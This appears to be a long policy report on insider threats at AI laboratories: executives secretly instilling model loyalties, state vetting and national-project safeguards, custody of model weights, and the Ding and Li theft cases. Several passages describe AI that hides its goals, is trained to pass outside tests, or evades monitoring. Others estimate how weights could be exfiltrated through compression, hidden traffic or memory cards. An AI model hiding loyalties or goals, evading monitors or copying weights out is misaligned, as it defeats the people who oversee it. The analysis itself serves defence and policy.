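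The president faces some limits. Military personnel must follow only legal orders, and the law of armed conflict requires an attack to be necessary, proportionate and directed at military targets. Military lawyers review new strike plans, even those drawn up during a crisis. Greg Weaver, a former official whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, said that a president cannot start a nuclear war just because he feels like it. But the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about an order's legality would more often lead to consultations and a revised order than to a refusal.

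Some members of Congress want to restrict a president's power to use nuclear weapons first. Dumbacher thinks their bills are unlikely to advance, although a poll found that 61 percent of Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority.

The main argument for letting the president alone decide whether to launch nuclear weapons is speed. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, which might leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. This argument hardly applies to a laboratory, where a chief executive's request to use a helpful-only model could usually wait a day for outside approval. The nuclear precedent therefore gives laboratories little reason to exempt their leaders from control, although it offers no tested way to control them.

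### Whether staff, rivals and governments would stop a leader

A chief executive still has to avoid being caught by the people around him. In the AXRP interview, Davidson said that if a company told its staff to keep quiet about a coup, the plan would backfire. He also thinks a coup is technically harder for a company than for a president, because a president can increase his power openly and claim legitimate reasons, while a company would have to hide its models' loyalties from employees and outside testers. Even five years later, someone might discover what the company had done by running a new test on a stored copy of the model.

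Employees are a weaker check when they do not understand what they are helping with, as in Kastner's story. They would also see less of the work as AI took over more of the research. Davidson's point counts most against a plan that requires many people to know its purpose.

Rival companies are another possible obstacle. If several laboratories have similar models, no single leader has a decisive advantage. Davidson thinks even two laboratories would bring much of the benefit, because each could use its AI to check the other's models for secret loyalties. The military could also use both companies' systems, with one system able to shut down the other.

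A close race would make Kastner's outcome less likely, since his scenario assumes one company is far ahead. Forethought still sees a serious risk when several companies have similar abilities. Rivals might not know how a leader is using an unreleased model, and the checks Davidson proposes would require companies to give competitors access to some of their most valuable work. Competition could also make each company less willing to accept controls that slow it down.

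The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently concerned government should be able to prevent a secret takeover by a chief executive, and that this would be much easier than preventing AI from developing the wrong goals. It recommends greater transparency first, then tamper-proof oversight of everyone who works at these companies. In the scenario, the government does create an oversight committee and remove the chief executive's special access, but only after he has altered the model. Much of the disagreement about government oversight is therefore about whether it would begin early enough.

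### Whether a leader could trust a secretly loyal AI

A leader who plans to rely on a secretly loyal AI has to worry about being deceived himself, because an AI that can hide its loyalty from everyone else might also be able to hide its own goals from him. Kastner points out that an AI that serves the chief executive and one that plans to betray him would look basically the same from the outside. Kastner hopes this uncertainty will discourage leaders from trying to use such an AI.

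Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, thought the risk might be enough to deter laboratory leaders. He argued that the head of a successful laboratory already has a comfortable life and might not want to accept even a 5 percent chance of helping AI take over.

Davidson was not convinced. A company's private tests for hidden goals might be much better than the tests outsiders use, and it could train a model to pass the outsiders' tests without teaching it to pass its own. The leader might also have already accepted some risk of hidden goals when he decided to release the model for ordinary business. Davidson saw no clear reason why making the model loyal to the leader would increase that risk.

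He did accept part of Filan's argument. Someone planning a coup would probably want to spread the AI through the military faster than rival companies could spread theirs, and a leader who worried about hidden goals would hesitate to do that. A commenter on Kastner's scenario added that a model that has to secretly pass its loyalty on to its successors needs to know how to get around monitoring, and could use the same skill to pass on goals of its own. These dangers would discourage a cautious leader but do little to stop one who was overconfident about his company's tests.

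Other doubts concern the scenario's later politics. One critic guessed that subtle manipulation of social media and political rivals could multiply the chief executive's odds of becoming the effective ruler by at most about ten, for example from 1:1,000 to 1:100. The critic also doubted that TikTok could ever have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in power by similar means, and thought that the people losing power would notice something was wrong.

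Defenders of the scenario replied that the AI could tailor its influence to each person and coordinate the work of millions of copies, and that the chief executive would start the campaign with money and prestige. The critic agreed that an AI with wildly superhuman political skills would probably succeed, but remained unsure how much such an AI could achieve in practice.

This exchange has little bearing on the earlier part of the scenario. If a chief executive secretly changed a model's loyalties but never gained political power, the laboratory's insider controls would still have failed, and its customers could be using a model that worked against them.

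## The view that laboratories need state security, and the objection that this moves the risk to government

Some people think laboratories need the state's security as well as their own, partly because a chief executive can repeal his security team's rules but not a law. A government can also investigate people's private lives before clearing them for secret work, share intelligence about foreign spies, prosecute espionage, and compel an unwilling company to cooperate. Critics answer that officials with this much power over a laboratory would become insiders themselves, and might be harder to control than the executives.

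Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make the practical case for state help in *AI Security Priorities*, which draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts. They estimate that a laboratory could reach SL3 within about a year and SL4 within two to three years using its own money. SL5 would take at least five years and need the state's help, because only a government can designate protected sites or run counterintelligence against another state's infiltrators.

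Three of the agenda's twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to laboratories and governments. They disclose that several of the recommendations, including the one for public-private partnerships on security, could bring business to Irregular. They do not list the proposal on background checks among those recommendations.

### What commercial background checks miss

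A technology company's usual check covers criminal records and past employment. A government clearance investigation also covers a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. It may include a polygraph, and lying to the investigators can be a crime. The purpose is to find out whether someone is open to bribery, blackmail or recruitment by a foreign service, which a clean criminal record does not show.

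Gekker and colleagues give two examples of threats that commercial checks missed. North Korean operatives have obtained remote technology jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, and a former Google engineer stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. The North Korean scheme is weak evidence for clearances, since meeting applicants in person and checking their documents might have exposed it. The Google case better supports checks that continue after hiring. The engineer, Linwei Ding, joined the company in 2019 and began copying files in 2022, so even a thorough investigation before he was hired might have found nothing.

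The agenda describes two ways the government could help. It could give AI researchers in sensitive jobs full security clearances, or run tailored investigations that use parts of the clearance process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance.

A full clearance would let staff read secret intelligence about who is trying to recruit them and let their company compete for classified contracts. But requiring one would exclude many of the people who do the work, because the United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens. A tailored check could cover foreign researchers, but Congress might have to authorize the government to investigate people who never handle its secrets. Gekker and colleagues warn that very strict vetting could slow research, drive away talented staff and leave a company dependent on a few cleared people.

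The experts ranked government-backed vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not place it among their ten most important priorities. They seem to have considered it a useful step that deserves more attention, but not the solution to the insider problem.

A laboratory can copy parts of a government clearance program on its own. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sorts staff into five tiers, with basic checks at the bottom and interviews with employees and their references at the top. Only people in the top tier may enter the most sensitive area without an escort, and even they must follow the two-person rule there. The standard presents these tiers as the closest a private company can feasibly come to a clearance program, and says companies may need government involvement to make their personnel security strong enough against the most capable states.

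Clearances have limits too. Snowden had a top-secret clearance, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) cautions that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are difficult to catch.

One part of the older system does apply to a laboratory's leadership. Before an American company can hold classified material, it needs a facility clearance, and its most senior manager must hold a personal clearance at the same level. The government could therefore force a company to choose between its chief executive and its classified work. But clearance investigators mainly look for reasons someone might betray the country to a foreign power or give in to pressure, so a rich, patriotic chief executive who wanted to run the country himself might pass easily.

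### Four degrees of state involvement

Proposals for state security range from background checks to nationalization in all but name. The table sorts them into four degrees.

| Degree | What the state adds | Who decides how models are used | New insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting only | Investigations and intelligence about recruiters | The company | Officials who can bar people from sensitive jobs |
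| Classified facilities | Guarded sites, isolated networks and secrecy law | The company | Site security and counterintelligence staff |
| Government-supervised project | Approval of major training runs and uses | The company, subject to an official veto | Supervisors and whoever appoints them |
| One national project | Money, staff, computing power and control of the work | The government | Project leaders, military commanders and the president |

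For classified facilities, Gekker and colleagues suggest starting with the US Department of Energy, whose laboratories already protect nuclear materials and secret weapons data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a setting in which researchers leave their personal devices outside and use work computers that run monitoring software.

The same paper cites two legal precedents for secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapons design information by default. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government block publication of a patent application with national security implications, even if the inventor never worked for the state. Congress could apply similar rules to algorithmic insights, although researchers would then find it harder to check one another's work.

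Vetting and classified facilities protect models against thieves and spies, but not against a chief executive with authorized access. The state can restrain the executive only if it can refuse particular uses of the models. That power also gives officials a say in what the most capable models do, which they could misuse just as the executive could.

### Safeguards for a single national project

The United States has not created a national AI project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to make one safer, without arguing for or against creating one. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive area.

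The government might not need to buy the companies. Under the Defense Production Act, it can require firms to accept defense contracts ahead of other work and can control the distribution of essential materials. A president could use these powers to reserve most of the available computing power for one project, effectively banning large training runs elsewhere. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act would allow this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

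Her first safeguard is a set of rules for reporting bad news upward. The technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. A smaller factor would mean more frequent reports. When she wrote, OpenAI's policy called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms, while Anthropic used a factor of four and Google DeepMind a factor of six. If effective compute grew 64-fold, these rules would trigger six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively.

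Reports would go to the project's board, to named officials in the executive branch, and to separate audit and risk-monitoring teams. A model might gain a dangerous ability between scheduled reports, so Hastings-Woodhouse also wants an emergency channel modeled on CRITIC. US agencies have used that system since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.

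CRITIC has a weakness as a model for insider controls. According to a 1979 description, any official could write a warning, but only the NSA could send it to its final recipients. That arrangement suits an agency watching foreign armies. But in an AI project, the threat might be a senior official, who would have an obvious reason to put an ally in the one office that could hold back a warning.

Staff who disagreed with their managers would have a formal dissent channel. A representative would argue their case so that they could remain anonymous, and the process would have to resolve the concern as well as record it. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes stronger whistleblower protection. An employee might need only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, rather than have to show a "substantial and specific danger".

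Pause protocols would define in advance the risks at which development must stop. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. Staff would have to report AI abilities well below the level that stops work, which would leave time to respond.

The board is the most important safeguard against a leader. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to consist of technical experts, with binding authority from Congress over decisions such as whether to train a new model or give an existing one more permissions. The head of a national project could not abolish a board established by law, whereas a laboratory's chief executive might persuade his company to dissolve an inconvenient committee.

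Much would still depend on who could appoint and dismiss the members. If the president could replace them at will, the board would offer little protection against a president. Her other safeguards include a division for international crises that would also plan responses to an attempted power grab inside the project, so she evidently does not take officials' trustworthiness for granted.

### Officials as insiders

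Forethought's list of likely coup leaders includes heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects. A national project would put all three in one chain of command. The president already has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. Most of the project's custodians would ultimately answer to him, so a second custodian would add little protection against him.

Some of the state's advantages also disappear when its leader is the insider. The threat of prosecution deters an engineer who might sell secrets, but a president can pardon people who break federal law on his orders. A government that grants clearances can also revoke them to remove critics. In 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In 2022, 55 years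 after his death, the Department of Energy vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

Secrecy would remove most of the outside witnesses. A classified project cannot invite strangers to watch its work the way the operator of the internet's root key does. Its employees could go to prison for telling a journalist what they had seen, whereas someone at a private laboratory mostly risks losing a job or being sued. Even senior politicians may not know enough to ask questions. In 1943, Senator Harry Truman's committee on wartime spending began to look into a plant that made plutonium for the atomic bomb, and the secretary of war asked him to stop. Truman did, and received a full briefing on the bomb only after he became president in 1945.

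Democratic governments have checks that private companies lack. Legislatures control government spending, courts can order officials to stop, and voters can replace the government. These checks can work slowly when the activity is secret. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate investigation led by Frank Church exposed illegal domestic spying by US intelligence agencies, some of it going back decades. The system did correct itself, as the inquiry led to permanent oversight committees in Congress. But a leader misusing very capable AI might need much less time than those agencies had.

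### The Manhattan Project spies

State security can also fail at its main task, keeping secrets. The Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program of the Second World War, had remote sites, armed guards, censored mail and its own counterintelligence agents. Its military head, Leslie Groves, tried to limit each worker to the facts the job required. Soviet intelligence still obtained a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy.

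The most damaging source was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to the project's Los Alamos laboratory with a British team. He had belonged to the German Communist Party, and British security officers cleared him despite a report of his communist past. The Americans relied on their judgment. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist from Harvard, separately offered information to the Soviets. David Greenglass, an army machinist at the same laboratory, passed on sketches of bomb parts.

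Fuchs and Hall spied out of conviction, so a search for debts or gambling would have revealed nothing. But a more careful investigation of Fuchs's politics might have kept him out. Groves's compartmentalization also worked less well at Los Alamos than elsewhere, because the scientists there needed to discuss problems across the whole design, as AI researchers often do.

American codebreakers identified Fuchs from intercepted Soviet messages, and he confessed in 1950, years after the damage was done. Prosecutors never charged Hall. No private company could have intercepted and decoded those messages. So although the leaks came from a state program, the case also supports the argument that laboratories need the state's help to find spies.

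The Fuchs case applies more directly to ideas than to model weights, which nobody can memorize. Fuchs could remember a bomb design and explain it to a courier, and an AI researcher could do the same with a new training method. A state-run project might therefore protect its weights well and still lose the knowledge a rival would need to train a similar model.

### Several independent holders and buyers

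An alternative is for three or four laboratories to have capable models and for governments and companies to buy from more than one of them. The laboratories could check one another's models for secret loyalties, as Davidson suggests, and each extra laboratory would improve the odds of finding one. Suppose each rival has an even chance of finding a secret loyalty in another company's model. At least one of three rivals working independently would then find it about 88 percent of the time. The figure would be lower if they all relied on the same flawed test, and they could not check at all without access to the model.

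Having several buyers also helps, because a laboratory with many customers can refuse one of them, even a government, and still survive. A single national project would have neither protection, since the government would be the only builder and could be the only buyer.

Having several holders also gives thieves more places to steal from. If each of four equally advanced laboratories has a 5 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 19 percent. To bring that combined risk down to the 5 percent of a single project, each laboratory would have to reduce its own risk to about 1.3 percent. The government could concentrate its best guards and counterintelligence officers on a single site, although that site would also be the main target for foreign spies.

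The other drawback is racing, because a company that pauses to fix a problem may lose customers and staff to one that does not. A national project would end this competition at home, but it might race against China instead. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that such a project would mainly aim to reach AGI before the country's adversaries. She urges its leaders to keep open the option of giving up on that goal if the evidence shows they cannot reach it safely.

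The choice depends mostly on whether foreign theft or a seizure of power from inside seems worse. One heavily guarded project makes sense to people who fear theft above all, but those who fear a seizure of power have good reason to accept more thefts if the technology then has more independent holders. Government vetting of staff at several private laboratories would reduce the risk of theft without adding much to the risk of a seizure, so it is easier to defend than either nationalization or leaving the companies alone.

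### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) tested whether a private company that holds frontier AI can refuse the state. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. After talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March, a label it normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

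The designation allowed the government to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. According to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), the ruling left the military free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but not to punish the company outside that transaction.

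A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation in September by two votes to one. It accepted that Anthropic could manipulate its own software, because the company trained the model and could in theory update it. The government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the military's version after delivery. In effect, the court treated the supplier as a possible insider. The reasoning has some force, since whoever trains a model could give it a secret loyalty. The same reasoning would apply to any other laboratory that sells to the military, and to the officials in charge of a national project.

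On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. News coverage up to early December reported no decision, so the second designation remained in force.

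The Pentagon's position has some merit, because an elected government, unlike a company's chief executive, answers to voters for how it fights wars. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued on television on 20 November that many defense contractors develop weapons, so a model they may not use for that work is of no use to them. But if the military can use AI for anything its own lawyers consider lawful, one fewer outsider can refuse it.

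Both sides can find support in the outcome so far. Anthropic kept its restrictions, and it had enough other customers and investors to survive the loss of military business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, more than any previous listing. But Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in missed business. A smaller laboratory might have given in, and the Pentagon could in any case turn to a rival with fewer objections. When several companies hold the technology, one can refuse the government without gaining a veto over what it does.

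### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The federal government has so far chosen to cooperate with laboratories rather than control their work. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a voluntary one-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. No court can enforce the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists four layers of protection each company agreed to put in place: controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

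A White House statement of 3 December gave the companies until 31 December to form the internal team and hire an auditor, and until 31 January 2027 to have minimum standards for internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees will aim to meet by the same January date. Most of the accord had therefore not yet been carried out in early December.

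Of the four elements that Mitch and colleagues think a security regime needs, the accord has the beginnings of requirements and verification but no enforcement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The accord's controls mostly concern what models do, such as hacking into other systems without permission. A chief executive who misused a model that worked as designed might not trigger any of these controls, although an independent board committee could ask about the misuse.

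Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by four officials and chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. It has commissioned a report on AI risks that will cover "model control and accountability". Its members did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department added its own task force on 5 November to stop foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters from compromising American AI.

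These bodies could give laboratories some things that laboratories cannot produce themselves, especially intelligence about spies and the threat of prosecution. They do not yet vet staff, supervise training or decide who may use a model. The Force's most concrete plan is a system through which laboratories will warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other failures. Emil Michael is in charge of building it. A month after the Force began work, he was still publicly calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic would have to report its worst security failures through Michael's system while his department is fighting the company in court, and he could use those failures as further evidence against it.

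## Whether model weights can be kept in custody when they can be copied

A vetted guard, a supervised site or a second custodian can protect model weights only if someone knows where the weights are. Nuclear plants track plutonium by weighing it, so they can tell that some is missing even when nobody saw it leave. A laboratory cannot detect copied weights this way, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

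### How nuclear material accounting works

A plant that handles plutonium or enriched uranium divides itself into areas and measures everything that crosses from one to another. Staff weigh each batch, analyze samples to find out how much bomb-usable material it contains, and close the container with a tamper-evident seal. From time to time they stop work, measure everything in the area and compare the result with the books:

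material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 300 kg. It should have 400 kg left. If staff find only 397 kg, they check the seals, repeat the measurements and look for material stuck in the pipes. If they still cannot find the missing 3 kg, they call in investigators.

The figures never match exactly, because instruments have errors and some material clings to equipment. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant that processed 8 tonnes a year with a 1 percent measurement error could lose 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs, without a clear sign in its books.

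Accounting can also reveal a loss that investigators never explain. In 1965, a private fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for at least 90 kg of highly enriched uranium. Investigators knew the uranium was missing and spent years on the suspicion that someone had sent it to Israel, but they never proved it.

### Why a count does not reveal a copy

Copying a model's weights leaves the original files in place, so an inventory would still match the records. An auditor could visit every authorized storage site and find every file present and complete without learning that a rival was running the same model.

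Seals carry over to model weights a little better than counts do. A laboratory can calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. But a thief who has to break the seal on a canister to get at plutonium can read and copy the weights without changing their fingerprint. The nearest substitute for a seal is a tamper-evident log of every time someone reads the weights. It works only if nobody can reach the file without going through the system that keeps the log.

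Recovering stolen model weights gives much less assurance than recovering stolen plutonium. Police can weigh the plutonium to check whether any is still missing, but they cannot tell how many times someone copied a stolen hard drive before they found it.

By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online. The French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked one of its models. Neither company could get the copies back. But both had given their weights to outsiders, so the leaks are weak evidence about a laboratory that keeps its weights in-house.

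### Slowing a copy down

The size of the weights gives a laboratory some protection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. The time needed to send it out is its size divided by the connection speed, so limiting the rate of outgoing data can lengthen a theft from a day to months.

| What the thief sends | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
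|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Weights compressed to four bits each | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 46 days |
| Weights compressed to two bits each | 250 gigabytes | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 2,000 pages of plain text | 6 megabytes | Half a second | 48 seconds |

The extra time gives the security team more chances to notice the leak. Suppose the team has a 5 percent chance of spotting it on any given day. It would probably miss a theft that took 22 hours, but over 93 days its chance of spotting the leak is 1 − 0.95⁹³, or about 99 percent. This assumes that the chance of detection each day is independent of the days before. A leak that looks like ordinary traffic on the first day may still look ordinary on the ninetieth, in which case the delay helps much less.

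Thieves can shorten the time by compressing the weights, though this usually lowers the model's quality. The leaked copy of Mistral's model was compressed. In the example above, compressing the weights to four bits cuts the chance of detection to about 91 percent, and compressing them to two bits cuts it to about 70 percent.

A laboratory also has to send out data all day to serve its customers. If a large service produces a million tokens a second (a token is a fragment of a word, about four characters long), its answers alone take up about 32 megabits a second, enough to carry a terabyte in about three days. A single, very low limit on all data leaving the data center is therefore impractical. The laboratory would have to send customers' answers through a separate channel that it checks, and hold all other outgoing traffic close to zero. An insider who then hid a terabyte of weights inside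 the answers, using 1 percent of that traffic, would need about 290 days to get them out.

An insider can carry weights out on physical media without using the network. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. An insider who could plug one into a machine with readable weights could fill it in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second. Nuclear plants put radiation detectors at their exits, but a memory card gives off no radiation, so a laboratory has to disable the ports on its machines, search people and destroy old drives on site.

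The protection this limit provides also depends on who can change it. An administrator who raises it from 1 megabit a second to 100 cuts the transfer time from 93 days to 22 hours. Requiring more than one person to authorize such changes would prevent an administrator from making them alone.

### Root keys and the machines that run a model

The internet's root key is only 2,048 bits long, so it could cross even the slow connection in about two thousandths of a second. Its operator protects the key by keeping the readable copy inside the hardware security module that created it. Staff send the module data to sign, and it returns only the signature. Backups leave the module in encrypted form.

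A laboratory can use the same method for weights in storage by encrypting the file and keeping the decryption key in a hardware module that several people must unlock together. A thief who copies the encrypted file cannot use it without the key, so the laboratory has to guard a key of a few bytes instead of a terabyte of weights.

This protection weakens once the model starts running, because chips need readable weights to calculate. The root key's operator uses its modules at a ceremony every few months, while a laboratory runs its models day and night on thousands of chips and has to load the weights again whenever it adds or replaces a machine. Engineers maintain the software that moves the weights, and researchers need to change them in training or examine them to learn how the model works. RAND notes that models are hard to isolate because they must be constantly available online.

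Confidential computing is meant to extend the protection of a hardware module to the chips that run the model. The processor isolates an area of memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read. It then sends a signed description of the software running there to a key server. If the description matches an approved version, the server releases the key, and the processor decrypts the weights inside the protected area. Nvidia has offered this on its AI chips since the H100, and its newer chips extend the protection to groups of processors working together.

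The method is already useful against a cloud provider's staff or an administrator who controls a server but has no say over the approved software. It does less to stop the people who write that software. An engineer could add a few lines that send the weights somewhere else, and the system would release the key if the new version were approved. The laboratory therefore needs independent reviewers to check every change, which is easier for a stable program that answers customers' requests than for research code that changes every day.

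Physical access is another weakness. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept data on its way to a server's memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and used them to undermine the checks on Nvidia's chips as well. The chip makers do not claim to protect against such physical attacks, so a laboratory still needs guards and a two-person rule around the machines.

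### The Ding and Li cases

The best-documented insider cases at AI companies involve documents and code. Nobody has publicly proved that an employee stole a frontier model's weights.

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took information about the chips and software Google uses to train and run large models. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. His indictment alleged that he first pasted the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

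BakerHostetler's *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the trial, says that Ding used routine credentials and approved tools. At the time, he was also setting up a company in China. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* describes how he had an intern use his badge so that he seemed to be at Google's office while he was in China pitching the venture. Google noticed suspicious activity and reported it only after the uploads had gone on for about a year.

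A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. Prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September, the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison for the trade-secret counts. He said the usual range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the theft was.

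Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage convictions reinstated, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that Ding is appealing his conviction. In October, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to him, including the one he founded. A laboratory could not have imposed these sanctions alone, but they came more than four years after the first uploads and cannot establish how many copies of the files exist.

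The claims against Xuechen Li remain allegations. Li joined Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped train its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025. That day, he received the last of about $7 million from selling his shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. The complaint also alleges that he renamed and compressed the files, deleted his browser history and system logs, and later admitted the theft in writing with his lawyer present.

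xAI says it checked employees' backgrounds, trained them in handling data, had a security team and followed a recognized federal security standard. When Li left, he also had to certify that he had returned everything. If the allegations are true, none of this prevented one engineer with broad access from copying files in a day.

The court's response shows how hard it is to prove that no copy remains. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), issued in September by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, required Li to hand over his devices and online accounts for examination and to list every place where he had stored xAI's information. He could not work on generative AI for a competitor until xAI confirmed that all its information in his possession had been deleted. The order relied partly on Li's honesty about where he had stored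 the information, and he could object that his answers might incriminate him. A nuclear inspector can check a suspect's account against the weight of the missing material, but xAI had no similar way to check that it had found every copy.

Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) says the alleged theft covered xAI's "entire code base". xAI also sued OpenAI, but in June 2026 the judge dismissed that case for the second time. After that ruling, heise online's *AI secrets* reported that the lawsuit against Li and an FBI investigation were still under way.

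Both men are accused or convicted of taking material far smaller than a model. Over the table's slower connection, a terabyte would take 93 days to transfer, but the text of Ding's 2,000 pages would take under a minute. Even a gigabyte of PDF files with diagrams would take only a little over two hours.

### What staff know

Some of a laboratory's most valuable secrets, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, are smaller still. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect this knowledge and identifies 44 ways it could leak, based on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts.

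They found no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to protect. The attention mechanism, which is central to nearly all current language models, is simple enough for an employee to leak unintentionally in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The experts thought leaks through people were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

A stolen idea is worth less than stolen weights to someone without the chips, data and engineers to use the idea, but it may be worth more to a well-equipped rival because it can improve every model the rival trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who gained two years of progress would need an eighth as much computing power. But some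 ideas lose their value within weeks because other researchers find them independently.

Their main answer is compartmentalization, which means dividing a project so that fewer people know all of it and keeping documents and code on fewer machines. This limits what one person can reveal, but researchers still remember what they learned when they leave work. At the strictest levels, the laboratory would also restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these restrictions to interfere with daily work more than measures that protect weights would.

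American law lets researchers take much of their knowledge to a competitor. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a rival. In xAI's case against OpenAI, the judge held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Even secrecy laws might not stop such knowledge from leaking, as the Manhattan Project's spies showed.

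Custody is therefore more realistic for weights than for know-how. Guarding the weights can still delay a rival that has stolen the method, because the rival would need time and computing power to turn it into a working model.

### What laboratories have promised

Anthropic made one of the more detailed public commitments to protecting model weights when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights. It also described early limits on outgoing data, which it expected eventually to be tight enough that thieves would struggle to get a model out before anyone noticed.

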